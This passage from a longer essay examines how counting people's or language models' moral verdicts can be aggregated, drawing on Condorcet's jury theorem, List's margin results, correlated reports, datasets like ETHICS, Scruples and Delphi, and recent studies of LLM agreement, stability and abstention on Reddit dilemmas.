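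In a counting program, each case takes the place of a judge. A competence of 0.6 means that 60% of the reports about good acts are positive and 60% of the reports about bad acts are negative. Real sources differ in competence, and adding weaker ones can make the majority less accurate. If one writer is right 90% of the time and two others are right 60% of the time, a majority of the three is right only 79% of the time. The program would do better to follow the first writer alone. It could also weight each writer according to competence, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes as the best procedure for independent judges. Anyone who is usually wrong gets a negative weight. But to set the weights, the designer has to know who is competent.

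### Share and margin

Condorcet's theorem gives the chance that a majority will be right before anyone has voted. A program has already counted its cases and needs to know how likely the majority is to be right given the way they split. The political philosopher Christian List (2004), in *On the significance of the absolute margin*, examined this question using a formula that also goes back to Condorcet. If the two answers were equally likely beforehand, the odds that the majority is right are

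(r / (1 − r))^m,

where m is the absolute margin, the number of cases on the larger side minus the number on the smaller side. With a competence of 0.6, each positive case multiplies the odds that the act is good by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each negative case divides them by 1.5. A positive and a negative case therefore cancel out, and only the surplus on one side counts.

With two positive cases out of three, the margin is 1, the odds that the act is good are 1.5 to 1 and the probability is 60%. With 510 positive cases out of 1,000, the margin is 20, the odds are about 3,300 to 1 and the probability is over 99.9%. Yet a two-thirds rule gives a verdict on the three cases and abstains on the thousand.

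List also takes account of how likely the answer was before anyone voted. The odds from the votes are multiplied by the prior odds, so an answer that seemed unlikely needs a larger margin. He calculated the margins needed to reach 99% certainty, including these:

| Competence | Prior probability 50% | Prior probability 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 115 | 230 |
| 0.55 | 23 | 46 |
| 0.6 | 12 | 23 |
| 0.75 | 5 | 9 |
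| 0.9 | 3 | 5 |

A counting program could use such a margin as its threshold. If mistakes are serious enough that q must be at least 80%, and both answers were equally likely beforehand, a margin of 4 is enough at a competence of 0.6. It doesn't matter whether the split is 4 to 0 or 104 to 100.

When a rule requires a fixed share of positive cases, adding cases can make the program abstain more often, even though it has more evidence. With a competence of 0.6, the positive share for a good act settles near 60% as the number of cases grows. A rule that requires two-thirds for "good" therefore gives that verdict 65% of the time with three cases, 29% of the time with 30 and about 1% of the time with 300. List proved the general result that a required share above the judges' competence becomes almost impossible to reach in a large enough jury. Lowering the threshold to 60% only partly solves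 this, since the share will still fall just below the threshold about half the time.

### When nobody knows the competence

The 99.9% figure for 510 out of 1,000 assumes a competence of 0.6. At that competence, about 600 of the 1,000 reports of a good act would be positive, and the chance of 510 or fewer would be less than one in a hundred million. So the designer should conclude that the assumptions are wrong before concluding that the act is good. Perhaps the competence for this act is close to one-half, or the reports aren't independent.

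Romeijn and Atkinson (2009) develop this objection in *A Condorcet Jury Theorem for Unknown Juror Competence*. They compare a jury of 10 that votes unanimously for guilt with a jury of 100 that votes 56 to 44. The larger jury's margin is 12 votes and the smaller jury's is 10, so by List's formula the larger jury's verdict is more reliable. But its close vote suggests that its jurors found the question harder than the unanimous jurors did.

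In their model, the jury's competence is equally likely to be any value between one-half and 1, and the vote provides evidence about which value it is. The probability that the majority is right then equals the probability that the true share is above one-half, calculated from the same beta distribution. This gives 99.95% for the 10 jurors and 88.4% for the 100. If the margin stays fixed while the jury grows, the probability falls towards 50%.

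The next table applies the different calculations to the same splits. All of them assume that the cases are independent.

| Positive cases | Positive share | Chance that true share exceeds two-thirds | Chance that act is good, competence 0.6 | Chance that act is good, competence unknown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 of 3 | 67% | 41% | 60% | 69% |
| 5 of 7 | 71% | 53% | 77% | 86% |
| 10 of 10 | 100% | 99% | 98% | 99.95% |
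| 56 of 100 | 56% | 1% | 99% | 88% |
| 510 of 1,000 | 51% | almost 0% | over 99.9% | 74% |
| 500 of 700 | 71% | over 99% | almost 100% | almost 100% |

Romeijn and Atkinson's model seems the best of these for a counting program, because nobody knows how competent bloggers are at judging a given act. The model still assumes that competence is at least one-half, so it can't detect a crowd that is usually wrong.

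The share can also be defended by appeal to List's *What is special about the proportion?*, which shows that it can matter if competence depends on the size of the jury. But competence may have to change drastically. Suppose a positive share of 70% is to carry the same weight with 10 cases as with 1,000. The margins are 4 and 400, so if competence is 0.6 in the small sample, it has to be about 0.501 in the large one. People plausibly write more about acts that are hard to judge, but it is implausible that their competence falls at exactly this rate.

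A two-thirds rule may also serve a purpose other than finding the correct answer. List mentions that it can protect minorities or make a decision more legitimate by ensuring that a large proportion of people endorse it. A household robot might reasonably avoid acts that a third of people object to, even if it were fairly sure that those people were wrong. The usual complaints about such rules would still apply. Goodin and List (2003) note in *Special Majorities Rationalized* that people often call them arbitrary and conservatively biased, and a robot that does nothing without a large majority favours leaving things as they are.

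### Reports that repeat one another

All these calculations treat each case as a new piece of evidence. If one blogger describes being caught stealing and nine others copy the story, the program has ten cases of the same theft. Romeijn and Atkinson make a similar point about their unanimous jury of 10, which may have reached its verdict through "mindless groupthink".

Statisticians express this loss of information as an effective sample size. If every pair of cases has the same correlation c, where 0 means that they are unrelated and 1 means that they always agree, then n cases are worth about

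n / (1 + (n − 1)c)

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.1, 1,000 reports are worth about 10. A million would also be worth about 10, because the effective number can never exceed 1/c.

For the 700 reports of lending money to a relative, the same correlation reduces the effective number to about 10. The Wilson interval then runs from about 41% to 90%, nearly as wide as the interval for seven independent reports. The correlation also shrinks the margin. If 510 of 1,000 reports are positive, the margin falls from 20 to roughly 0.2, and at a competence of 0.6 the probability that the act is good falls from over 99.9% to about 52%. This adjustment is rough because the exact answer depends on how the reports are related.

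Removing copies and counting each author or event only once both help. But people can agree for the same reasons without having read each other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls these reasons common causes and gives shared evidence, language and concepts as examples. A secret ballot prevents voters from influencing one another's votes, but doesn't make them independent if they have all seen the same misleading evidence. For this kind of reason, the political philosopher John Rawls doubted that votes could be independent enough for Condorcet's theorem. Bloggers who grew up in the same country have gone to similar schools and watched the same television, and language models trained on much the same text have a similar problem.

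Common causes of people's judgements limit how accurate a majority can be. Suppose a society's upbringing makes each person right 70% of the time on four-fifths of acts, but misleads them on the other fifth, where each is right only 30% of the time. Average competence is 62%, so someone who applied Condorcet's theorem carelessly would expect the majority verdict of 1,000 people to be almost certainly right. In fact the majority will be right on about 80% of acts, however many more people the program consults. The correlation between any two people being right is only about 0.11, which most designers would consider harmless.

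The size of the majority doesn't show when it is wrong either. About 70% of people agree on each act, whether their upbringing has helped or misled them. A two-thirds rule would therefore give a verdict in both cases instead of abstaining, and would be wrong a fifth of the time.

Condorcet's assumptions of independence and competence are therefore hard to satisfy together. A designer can make independence more plausible by considering each set of shared influences separately, since people with the same upbringing may still differ for unrelated reasons. But some of those influences are misleading, and under them competence falls below one-half. Averaging over all the influences may raise competence above one-half, but then the judgements are no longer independent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a more modest theorem that avoids this conflict. It requires only that people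 be competent more often than they are incompetent, and it implies that larger crowds do better but never become infallible. A very large crowd is right about as often as its shared influences favour the correct answer.

This is a reason to prefer variety to volume. Ten reports from people with different backgrounds may be stronger evidence than another thousand from the same blog service. The Hokkaido group's plan to compare several languages makes sense for this reason. Agreement between languages would still be weaker evidence than it looks, because people who speak different languages often watch the same films and follow the same news.

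### What people choose to write about

A program can only count what people write down, and they are more likely to write about unusual events. Imagine 1,000 loans of a bicycle to a neighbour, of which 950 end well and 50 end badly. If 2% of the satisfied lenders write about it and 60% of the dissatisfied ones do, the program finds 19 positive posts and 30 negative ones. The positive share is 39%, so a program that abstains only between 40% and 60% classifies lending a bicycle as bad, although 95% of the loans went well.

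As with the pet owners who wrote about contraception, a larger archive would not correct this. To recover the 95%, the designer would need to know how often each kind of lender writes, which the posts don't show.

Rzepka and Araki recognised part of this problem in 2014. They wrote that sensation-seeking media spread skewed information, so exceptions shape people's image of other countries and customs. They noted that much of what people call experience is second-hand, from conversation, television or books. They still hoped that machines would judge more fairly than people, because machines can consult millions of experiences and don't avoid inconvenient viewpoints. But if the news has already distorted what those millions of people believe and write, a program that counts their posts impartially will reproduce the distortion.

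Reporting habits can also make positive and negative cases unequal as evidence. List shows that the absolute margin alone does not determine the strength of the evidence when people recognise one answer more reliably than the other. Suppose 80% of reports about good acts are positive, but so are 45% of reports about bad acts, because people like to present their own choices in a good light. Each positive report then multiplies the odds that the act is good by 0.80/0.45, or about 1.8. Each negative report multiplies them by 0.20/0.55, or about 0.36, so it takes almost two positive reports to offset one negative report.

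If 60 of 100 reports are positive, the majority favours the act, but 60 is closer to the 45 expected for a bad act than to the 80 expected for a good one. With equal prior odds, the act is about 380 times as likely to be bad as good. The evidence is balanced when about 64% of reports are positive, so an ambiguity band centred on 50% would be in the wrong place. A designer could estimate the 45% and 80% rates from acts that people have already rated, although the rates may be different for theft than for cookery, because people who write about theft have something to hide.

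### Whether most people are right about morality

Competence has a meaning only if there is a correct verdict to find. Dietrich and Spiekermann, in *Jury Theorems*, call the existence of an objectively correct alternative the main metaphysical assumption behind theorems like Condorcet's. Critics have long doubted that it holds outside factual questions. The economist Duncan Black, who rediscovered Condorcet's work in the 1950s, dismissed the idea of an independent standard of correctness in elections, and one can also doubt that there is a correct answer to whether it is wrong to eat a cow.

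According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a standard that a society has constructed for itself would satisfy the assumption, as long as it exists before the vote and doesn't depend on the result. A rule against breaking promises could qualify. The assumption therefore doesn't require moral facts that hold for everyone everywhere. But if "correct" merely meant "whatever the majority of these bloggers approves of", the majority would be right by definition and the theorem would add nothing.

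If there is a standard, ordinary people only have to be right slightly more often than a coin toss for the theorem to apply. They also have practice, since almost everyone has lied, been lied to and had to decide whether to forgive a lie. Rzepka and Araki based their approach on the assumption that most people express ethically correct opinions about the behaviour of others, and they add that people are usually right even when they are wrong about their reasons. The assumption is plausible for everyday acts, especially because people have less to gain from a convenient answer when they judge a stranger than when they judge themselves.

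Some philosophers extend this confidence in voters' competence from matters of fact to questions of value. Hawthorne, in *Voting in Search of the Public Good*, argues that the purpose of a ballot is, at least in some cases, to identify which policy will best promote the public good. Another philosopher, David Estlund, rejects Condorcet's competence assumption and calls the theorem "too shaky a basis" for defending democracy.

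The history of slavery strongly supports the sceptics. In many societies most free people accepted slavery, and their agreement came from shared interests and upbringing, so collecting more of their opinions would only have made the wrong verdict look more certain. Enslaved people had the best reason to see what was wrong but left far fewer written records. A program that counted opinions in texts from these societies would mostly have counted those of slave owners and their neighbours.

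Reports of consequences face a further objection, because the writer may only be recording whether the act turned out well for himself. Some versions of the jury theorem cover people who vote in their own interest, and under suitable assumptions the majority then finds what is good for most of the voters. If ten people split the proceeds of a theft and all ten report that it turned out well, the majority has correctly identified what was good for the thieves. The victim's report is outvoted even though it describes why the theft was wrong.

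Sometimes people have no single question to be competent on, because the question is ambiguous. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is often the real problem in politics. For example, it may be unclear whether an election should find the candidate who best serves the public or the one who best satisfies voters' preferences. The short inputs to the Hokkaido programs are similarly ambiguous, so two people who disagree about "stealing a car" may each be right about the theft they have in mind.

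A designer could try to settle the dispute by measuring how often reports are correct. This is easiest for acts such as kidnapping a child, where hardly anyone doubts the answer, but those are also the acts on which people least need a counting program's advice. For eating meat or taking revenge, the designer would first need a correct answer from a source other than the crowd. Results from the easy cases don't apply here, because people who are right about kidnapping 95% of the time may be wrong about revenge more than half the time.

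## Counting the verdicts of people and of language models

When a program counts verdicts instead of consequences, each case is one person's judgement of an act or one answer from a language model. The designer still has to decide how many verdicts must agree and what the program should do when too few do.

### Early datasets and their disputed cases

Early systems and datasets of this kind differ most in how they handled disputed cases. Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson, who helped to found machine ethics, left out disputed cases. The method described on their project website, Machine Ethics, starts with cases on which there is general agreement about the right action. From these the Andersons work out which features of a case matter and which duties correspond to them, and then derive a principle for balancing the duties when they conflict. *Towards Theory-based Moral AI* (Takeshita, Rzepka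 and Araki, 2023) describes their medical program as using inductive logic programming, a technique that finds general rules in examples. A later program, GenEth, extended this work to other fields. The judges were ethicists, and "general agreement" has no fixed percentage. Given a new dilemma, the programs apply the principle without counting verdicts, so they may give a verdict even where ethicists disagree.

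Dan Hendrycks and colleagues published ETHICS, a set of moral test questions, in 2021. Some of the questions come from Am I the Asshole?, a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. They kept a post only if at least 95% of the voters agreed. They would therefore drop a post with votes split 90 to 10, although it would pass every threshold that the Hokkaido group tried.

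Scruples, which Nicholas Lourie and colleagues built from the same forum, keeps the disputed posts because it requires no minimum agreement. It has about 625,000 judgements of 32,000 posts, or roughly 20 per post. If 12 of 20 people blame the writer, the correct answer for a model is that 60% do.

In 2018 Ritesh Noothigattu and colleagues built a voting system from the Moral Machine, a website that asks visitors whom a driverless car should spare in an unavoidable accident. They used the choices of about 1.3 million people to model each person's preferences, then combined these models into one that predicts what the voters would choose in a new accident. The system picks the top option, however small its lead. That makes sense for a car that will hit someone whatever it does, but it would be a poor rule for a program that can withhold a verdict.

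The Hokkaido group also moved from consequences to verdicts. In 2023 Takeshita, Rzepka and Araki published a Japanese dataset of about 20,000 sentences, modelled on the part of ETHICS that covers everyday morality. Crowdworkers, who do small paid tasks online, supplied the material. Each sentence describes an act labelled either acceptable or wrong. There is no third label, so an act that people disagree about must be given one side's label or left out of the dataset.

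### What a filter does to a benchmark

Dropping split cases makes a benchmark easier. A benchmark might contain 1,000 forum posts, 600 with nearly unanimous verdicts and 400 with disputed ones. If a model matches the majority verdict on 95% of the first group and 60% of the second, it matches on 810 posts and scores 81%. If the designer removes the disputed posts, the same model scores 95%.

The filter works like abstention, except that the designer abstains before the test and the model does not learn to abstain. In this example, the benchmark covers 60% of the posts. A program that abstained on the other 400 could fairly report 95% accuracy at 60% coverage. But a model that cannot abstain will answer when a user asks about one of those 400, and will be wrong about two times in five.

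There is still a good reason to filter disputed questions out of a test. If people split 55 to 45 on a question, it seems unfair to mark a model wrong for giving the minority answer. But the filtered test covers only questions that hardly anyone disputes, so it is a mistake to treat the score as a measure of moral judgement in general.

Filtering does more harm in training. A model normally learns by raising the probability it gives to the correct label. If all the labels come from near-unanimous cases, training always rewards high confidence, and the data includes no example for which 50% is the right answer. The model may then be as confident about taking revenge as about kidnapping a child. Scruples avoids this, because a model that gives 99% to one side of an evenly split post scores badly. A designer could also add a third label for disputed acts, though someone would have to decide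 how much disagreement makes an act disputed.

### Delphi

Delphi learned from a much larger collection of verdicts, most of them on short descriptions of everyday acts. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2025), who give the fullest account of Delphi in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment*, combined four existing datasets into the Commonsense Norm Bank, which has 1.7 million judgements. They used it to train a language model with 11 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that a model learns). About 1.5 million of the judgements came from one dataset, Social Chemistry, and only 21,000 from ETHICS, whose situations Jiang and colleagues label "unambiguous". Most of the crowdworkers who supplied the judgements were educated, white and from the United States. *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (2021), the first paper on Delphi, explains that the Norm Bank took the judgements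 from the earlier datasets "as is", so any disagreement that those datasets had resolved or discarded was also missing from Delphi's training data.

Delphi predicts what the crowdworkers would say instead of looking up cases, so it can answer about acts that none of them judged. It calls killing a bear wrong, killing a bear to save a child okay, and killing a bear to please a child wrong. The Hokkaido program would probably have found no blog posts about the last two. But it could display its positive share, while a user who reads "it's wrong" from Delphi can't tell whether 55% or 99% of people would agree.

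Delphi matched the crowdworkers' labels on 92.8% of the Norm Bank examples that it had not seen in training. GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, matched them on 79.5%. Jiang and colleagues conclude that general training doesn't fully equip a language model to predict moral judgements. But the comparison favours Delphi, because Delphi had learned from the same datasets that supplied the test and GPT-4 had received no examples. The older GPT-3 rose from 60.2% to 82.8% when Jiang and colleagues put some examples in its prompt. Some of Delphi's lead over GPT-4 therefore probably comes from familiarity with the Norm Bank's wording and labelling.

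Delphi reached 86.9% accuracy after training on just 0.1% of the examples, fewer than 2,000 judgements. The remaining 99.9% added about six percentage points. Most of the test must therefore have been fairly easy, at least for a model already trained on a lot of information about the world. The variety of the examples mattered as well as their number. A mixture of simple acts ("speaking") and acts in context ("speaking loudly in a library") gave 89.7% accuracy, compared with 87.1% for a set of simple acts seven times as large.

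Critics questioned what the labels measured. *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) points out that Delphi answered "it's bad" to drinking soy milk with a soy allergy, which is medical advice, and "you shouldn't" to drinking coffee as a Mormon, which is a religious rule. It also doubts that anyone could say what a representative sample of moral situations would look like. Jiang and colleagues reply to the first point that they included both moral and social norms on purpose, because moral psychology has found no coherent line between them. This seems reasonable for predicting what people will say, but it is less helpful to someone who wants to know whether an act is immoral or merely unwise, since both get the same answer.

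### Language models and forum majorities

Newer studies mostly test general-purpose language models on longer dilemmas, many of them from the same Reddit forum. Users there can choose among five verdicts: only the writer is at fault, only the other person is, both are, neither is, or there isn't enough information. The last is a form of abstention, but "neither is at fault" is not, because it clears both people.

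Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025), in *Normative Evaluation of Large Language Models with Everyday Moral Dilemmas*, gave 10,826 posts to seven models, three times each (twice for GPT-4, because of the cost). In one post, a woman had refused to go into a shop and buy emergency contraception for her 18-year-old sister, who was too anxious to ask the staff for it. The forum blamed the writer. The models split as follows:

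| Verdict | Models |
|---|---|
| Only the writer at fault | GPT-3.5, Llama 2 |
| Only the sister at fault | Claude Haiku, PaLM 2 |
| Both at fault | Gemma |
| Neither at fault | GPT-4, Mistral |

No verdict received more than two of the seven models' votes. Grouped by whether they blame or clear the writer, the verdicts are four to three in her favor, a positive share of 57%. A simple majority rule would clear her, an explicit error when measured against the forum's verdict. With an ambiguity band of 40–60%, the rule would abstain.

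Across all the posts, Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that the models often disagreed with one another, but that together they came close to the forum's verdicts. One would hope for this from a majority vote, since mistakes peculiar to one model can cancel out. However, the forum's official verdict is the one in the comment with the highest score (upvotes minus downvotes), rather than a count of verdicts. It therefore doesn't show whether users all agreed or were split almost evenly. Users can also read earlier comments before voting, and may upvote a comment because it is funny.

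In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026), the same two researchers tested four later models on 2,939 posts from early 2025. Any two of the models agreed on between 63.4% and 77.3% of the posts, with an average of 70.8%. These percentages are high partly because more than half of the models' verdicts blamed only the other person, so two models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for this and is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for complete agreement, was between 0.32 and 0.62.

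*Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) reports that models agreed with the human vote on 62% to 88% of a different set of 100 dilemmas. With so few dilemmas, the standard error is around four points, so models near the middle of that range are hard to rank. The experiment also compared decisions with and without a description of the consequences. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a 2026 model from Anthropic, made the same decision both times on 84 of the 100 dilemmas, which suggests that the models mostly judge the act as described.

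Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers on the ethical competence of language models and found that the evaluations focus mainly on whether models can match human judgements of carefully chosen scenarios. A high score can show that a model predicts majorities well, but it provides little information about acts for which the majority is narrow.

### When people disagree

Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025), in *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, tested whether models also match the size of the majority. They collected 22,451 forum posts from the second half of 2024 and had a model rewrite each one, because language models train heavily on Reddit and might recognise the forum's style. They kept only the 7.2% that a model never identified as coming from the forum. This left 1,618 dilemmas with 51,776 human verdicts, about 32 per dilemma, each either "acceptable" or "unacceptable". They dropped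 verdicts that blamed both people or neither, or asked for more information, so the data show disagreement between these two answers but not people's reasons for refusing to choose.

For each dilemma, Russo and colleagues asked a model for as many verdicts as people had given, then compared the share of "acceptable" verdicts from each. If 60% of the human verdicts and 90% of the model's were "acceptable", the difference is 0.30. The average difference was about 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the best Claude models. A panel that pooled answers from all the models had the smallest average difference, 0.22.

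The models matched people well when at least 90% of people agreed, and much worse when people were divided. On the most disputed dilemmas, the average difference was about 0.34 for the GPT models and 0.30 for the panel. Some increase is inevitable for any model that always gives the majority's answer, since it would be off by 0.05 when 95% of people agree and by 0.45 when 55% do. But the models were still one-sided. On a dilemma that splits people evenly, a difference of 0.34 means the model gives one answer 84% of the time.

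This is a serious problem for a rule that counts a model's answers. The widest ambiguity band that Rzepka and Araki tried ran from 20% to 80%, so if a model gave one answer 84% of the time, the rule would still return a verdict on a question that divides people evenly. Russo and colleagues found that even the best models often settled on a single answer in such cases, usually "acceptable".

The models also gave a narrower range of reasons than people did. Russo and colleagues sorted the values in people's and models' explanations into 60 groups, such as autonomy and honesty. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of all the values they mentioned, while people's top ten made up 35.2%. They then sampled sets of values that people mention when they discuss a given topic, and told the model to reason from a different set each time. They report that this improved the match with people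 by 64.3%. Prompts can therefore make a model's answers more varied, but the variety here came from data about people, so a designer who wants to know how divided people are about a new kind of act still needs to ask some people.

A study can also preserve disagreement by allowing more than two answers. In *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment*, Kostiuk, Enevoldsen and colleagues (2026) used 3,023 dilemmas from a Danish radio programme on which a panel, usually of three guests, advises listeners. They listed every course of action that the panel recommended or advised against, including minority suggestions, and checked which of these a model also proposed. The lists averaged about eight courses of action per dilemma. But the guests talk to each other on air, so their judgments are not independent, and Kostiuk and colleagues acknowledge that guests may avoid controversial opinions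 in public.

### Asking one model many times

Researchers often ask a model the same question several times and take its most common answer. Combining several answers from one program is older than chatbots. In *The Moral Choice Machine* (2019), Jentzsch, Schramowski and colleagues put each act into ten questions, such as "Is it okay to…?" and "Should I…?". Their program used a model trained on large amounts of text to measure whether "yes" or "no" was closer in meaning to each question, then averaged the ten results.

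Such averages reduce the effect of chance and of odd wording. If a model calls an act wrong in 80% of its answers, the majority of three answers will call it wrong 89.6% of the time, and the majority of eleven about 98.8% of the time. The arithmetic is the same as in Condorcet's theorem, but the majority converges on the model's most common answer, whether or not that answer is correct. If most people think the act is fine, asking the model a hundred times only makes the majority more likely to disagree with them. A hundred answers from one model are like a hundred interviews with one person who sometimes changes his mind, and by the earlier formula for dependent reports they count for little more than the verdict of one judge.

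Van Nuenen and Sachdeva measured this stability by asking each of their four models about every post three times. GPT-4.1 gave the same verdict all three times on 96.1% of the posts, and DeepSeek V3 on 86.6%. They used whichever answer appeared at least twice as the model's reference verdict. They left out 40 posts on which three runs gave three different verdicts, which again removed the most uncertain cases.

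They then retold posts from another point of view, for instance in the third person, without changing the conflict, and GPT-4.1 changed 17.2% of its verdicts. It changed 39% of its verdicts on a sample of 100 unaltered posts when they moved the same instructions from the user's message to the system prompt, where developers normally put a model's standing instructions. Three identical answers to one version of the question therefore don't even show that the model will keep its verdict when someone asks slightly differently.

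Repeated answers still help identify fragile verdicts, because the more a model's answers to the original post varied, the more likely its verdict was to change when the wording changed. According to van Nuenen and Sachdeva's statistical model, the chance of a change was roughly 15% to 25% for posts on which the answers hardly varied, and 35% to 55% for posts on which they varied a lot. A designer could reasonably have a program abstain when its answers vary. This would catch some unstable verdicts, but it would miss cases in which the model is consistent and people are divided.

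Averaging can also produce a pattern that none of the separate answers has. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) tested whether models rank moral principles consistently, meaning that a model that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. The experiment presented each pair of principles at six levels of severity and in two orders, then averaged the 12 resulting probabilities. After averaging, four of the five models appeared to follow nearly the same consistent ranking. But these rankings did not match any that the models had followed before averaging. If a model chooses care over loyalty 95% of the time in serious cases and 35% of the time in mild ones, the average of 65% does not show that its choice depends on severity.

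### Pooling different models

Answers from different models should tell us more than repeated answers from one, as long as the models make different mistakes. Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Aggregation and Targeted Embedding Optimization for Collective Moral Reasoning*, pooled four or five models on 42,501 forum dilemmas. Each model scored how acceptable an act was from 0 to 1 under each of five headings: justice, virtue, duty, utilitarianism and common sense. The pooling method estimates the models' reliability and the verdicts together:

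1. Start with a guess at the scores that each model typically gives to acceptable and unacceptable acts.
2. Use these to calculate the probability that each act is acceptable, given all the models' scores.
3. Use those probabilities to re-estimate each model's typical scores and how much they vary.
4. Repeat until the estimates stop changing.

A model has more influence if its scores for acceptable and unacceptable acts are far apart and vary little. In the four-model pool, GPT-3.5 gave acceptable acts an average of 0.55 and unacceptable ones 0.27. Llama 2 13B, a smaller model from Meta, gave them 0.53 and 0.40, and its scores varied about as much as GPT-3.5's. A low score from GPT-3.5 was therefore stronger evidence that an act was unacceptable than a low score from Llama.

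Yuan and colleagues tested the weighting by adding a fake model that gave every act a score of 0 or 1 at random. With simple averaging, the fake model agreed with the pooled verdict more closely than any real model did, because the real models' scores were mostly near the middle. If four models each give 0.55, a fifth score of 0 lowers the average to 0.44 and a fifth score of 1 raises it to 0.64, so the random score decides the verdict. The weighted method gave the fake model little influence. This is a good argument against averaging scores, although a plain majority vote would also limit the damage, since the fake model would have only one vote in five.

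The test shows that the method can detect random noise, which is much easier to detect than a shared mistake. In step 2, the method multiplies the evidence from the different models as if their errors were independent. It also has no outside standard, so a model counts as reliable when it fits the pattern the models produce together. If four models share a prejudice and the fifth doesn't, the fifth will look unreliable and lose influence. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this. They aim for coherence rather than correctness, and evaluate the models against the pooled opinion, not people's verdicts.

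Yuan and colleagues also tried to adjust the models that disagreed most with the pool. This worked for Llama 2 13B among models from different companies. Its F-score against the pooled verdicts on duty, for example, rose from 37.7 to 59.0 in the four-model pool. The adjustment failed in a pool of four Llama models, where the weakest model's scores fell. They explain that these models had too little agreement to learn from. Models from one company evidently don't always agree, so a designer has to measure how similar their errors are.

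Shared influences limit how useful a vote among models can be, as they do for a vote among people who share an upbringing. Models learn from much the same websites and books, and may also learn from similar human feedback or from text that other models wrote.

The evidence on how much real models' errors overlap is mixed. Their answers to famous dilemmas are very similar. In *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025), seven of eight models would divert a runaway trolley to save more people, and one declined to choose. All eight, when pressed, said that Heinz, the man in a dilemma Kohlberg made famous, was justified in stealing a drug. But students and philosophers have written about these examples for decades, so the models may be repeating the same discussions. On the less familiar forum posts, van Nuenen and Sachdeva's models disagreed nearly 30% of the time, and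 Sachdeva and van Nuenen found that pooling the verdicts brought them closer to the forum's.

The verdict shares of the panel of models that Russo and colleagues assembled differed from people's by 0.22 on average, compared with 0.25 for the best single models. This is a real gain, especially as the panel included weaker models. But on the most disputed dilemmas the panel was still off by about 0.30, so pooling had removed only a small part of the error. If the models' errors had differed in direction, the panel should have come much closer to an even split, so many of the models apparently leaned the same way.

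Takeshita and colleagues combined moral theories instead of opinions, because common sense may be wrong. They trained one model each on utilitarianism, deontology (the ethics of duty) and virtue ethics, and weighted them equally, partly because a survey of philosophers had found similar support for all three. They rescaled the scores so that no theory would dominate just because its scores were larger, then used the results to rank possible actions. However, the training data came from ETHICS, for which non-specialist crowdworkers had supplied the examples, so the crowd's opinions still influenced the verdict, though less directly. For utilitarianism, the workers judged only the well-being of the person in each example, whereas a utilitarian would consider everyone affected.

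### How often models give no verdict

Whether a language model abstains on a moral question depends heavily on how the question is asked. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva compared several formats, most of which asked for one of the forum's five verdicts. The model gave no verdict 0.2% of the time when it had to explain itself before choosing, and 2.0% of the time when the instructions were in the system prompt. When the researchers entered only the story, without instructions, 21.0% of the replies contained no verdict. The share of replies that blamed only the writer fell to 9.2%, from 38.2% in the standard format. Many replies offered sympathy and practical advice instead.

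The 21% is approximate because another language model had to sort the free replies into verdicts. Two people who sorted 100 of them agreed on only 66.1%, and one distinction they found difficult was between "no one is at fault" and "no verdict". Still, sorting errors alone are unlikely to explain the gap between 21% and the 0.2% and 2.0%. A multiple-choice benchmark can therefore make a model seem much more likely to give a verdict than it would be in conversation. In the earlier study by Sachdeva and van Nuenen, outright refusals were even rarer, at less than 0.1% of queries, and the researchers either repeated those queries or recorded them as requests for more information.

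An abstention rate doesn't show whether a model abstains on the right questions. Suppose people disagree about 25 of 100 dilemmas, and a model abstains on 21. If all 21 are disputed, the model answers only four disputed dilemmas and all 75 clear ones. If it abstains at random, only about five of the 21 will be disputed, so it will answer about 20 disputed dilemmas and leave about 16 clear ones unanswered.

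Researchers could test this with datasets that keep the human votes, such as Scruples and the one by Russo and colleagues. They could call a dilemma disputed when between one-third and two-thirds of people find the act acceptable, then measure coverage and explicit errors separately for disputed and clear dilemmas. The test should also compare ways of triggering abstention, such as variation in one model's answers, disagreement between models, and a direct question to a model about how divided people are. Variation in one model's answers will probably do worst on disputed dilemmas, since the models in Russo and colleagues' study tended to repeat one answer even when people were evenly split.

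## Contradictory verdicts across related cases

A counting program settles each question separately, so its verdicts on related questions can contradict one another even when nobody it counts is inconsistent. Suppose three judges consider whether it is wrong to tell a friend that her business plan will fail:

| | This act causes harm | Acts that cause harm are wrong | This act is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
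| Judge 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| Judge 2 | yes | no | no |
| Judge 3 | no | yes | no |
| Majority | yes | yes | no |

Each judge's answers are consistent. Judge 2 expects the friend to be hurt but thinks that some harm is justified, while Judge 3 objects to causing harm but doesn't expect any here. Yet the majority answers contradict each other. Most judges say that the act causes harm, most say that acts that cause harm are wrong, and most say that this act is not wrong.

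Adding more judges doesn't solve this problem, which is often called the discursive dilemma. If each judge were replaced by a thousand people with the same views, the majorities would be the same. If Condorcet's theorem applied to all three questions, the majority of a very large crowd would almost certainly be right about each, and true statements can't contradict one another. A contradiction between a large crowd's majority verdicts therefore suggests that the theorem's assumptions fail for at least one question, but it doesn't show which one.

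### How large a majority prevents contradictions

Judgement aggregation is the study of how to combine people's yes-or-no answers to logically connected questions. Dietrich and List (2007), in *Judgment Aggregation by Quota Rules*, examine rules that accept a statement if the number of people who accept it reaches a threshold. The threshold can differ between statements, including between a statement and its negation. If neither reaches its threshold, the rule gives no answer on that question.

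If all the thresholds are the same, the share needed to rule out contradictions depends on the largest set of statements that can't all be true but become consistent when any one is removed. If that set has k statements, the share must be more than (k − 1)/k. In the example, any two of the majority's three claims could be true together, so k is 3 and the share must be more than two-thirds.

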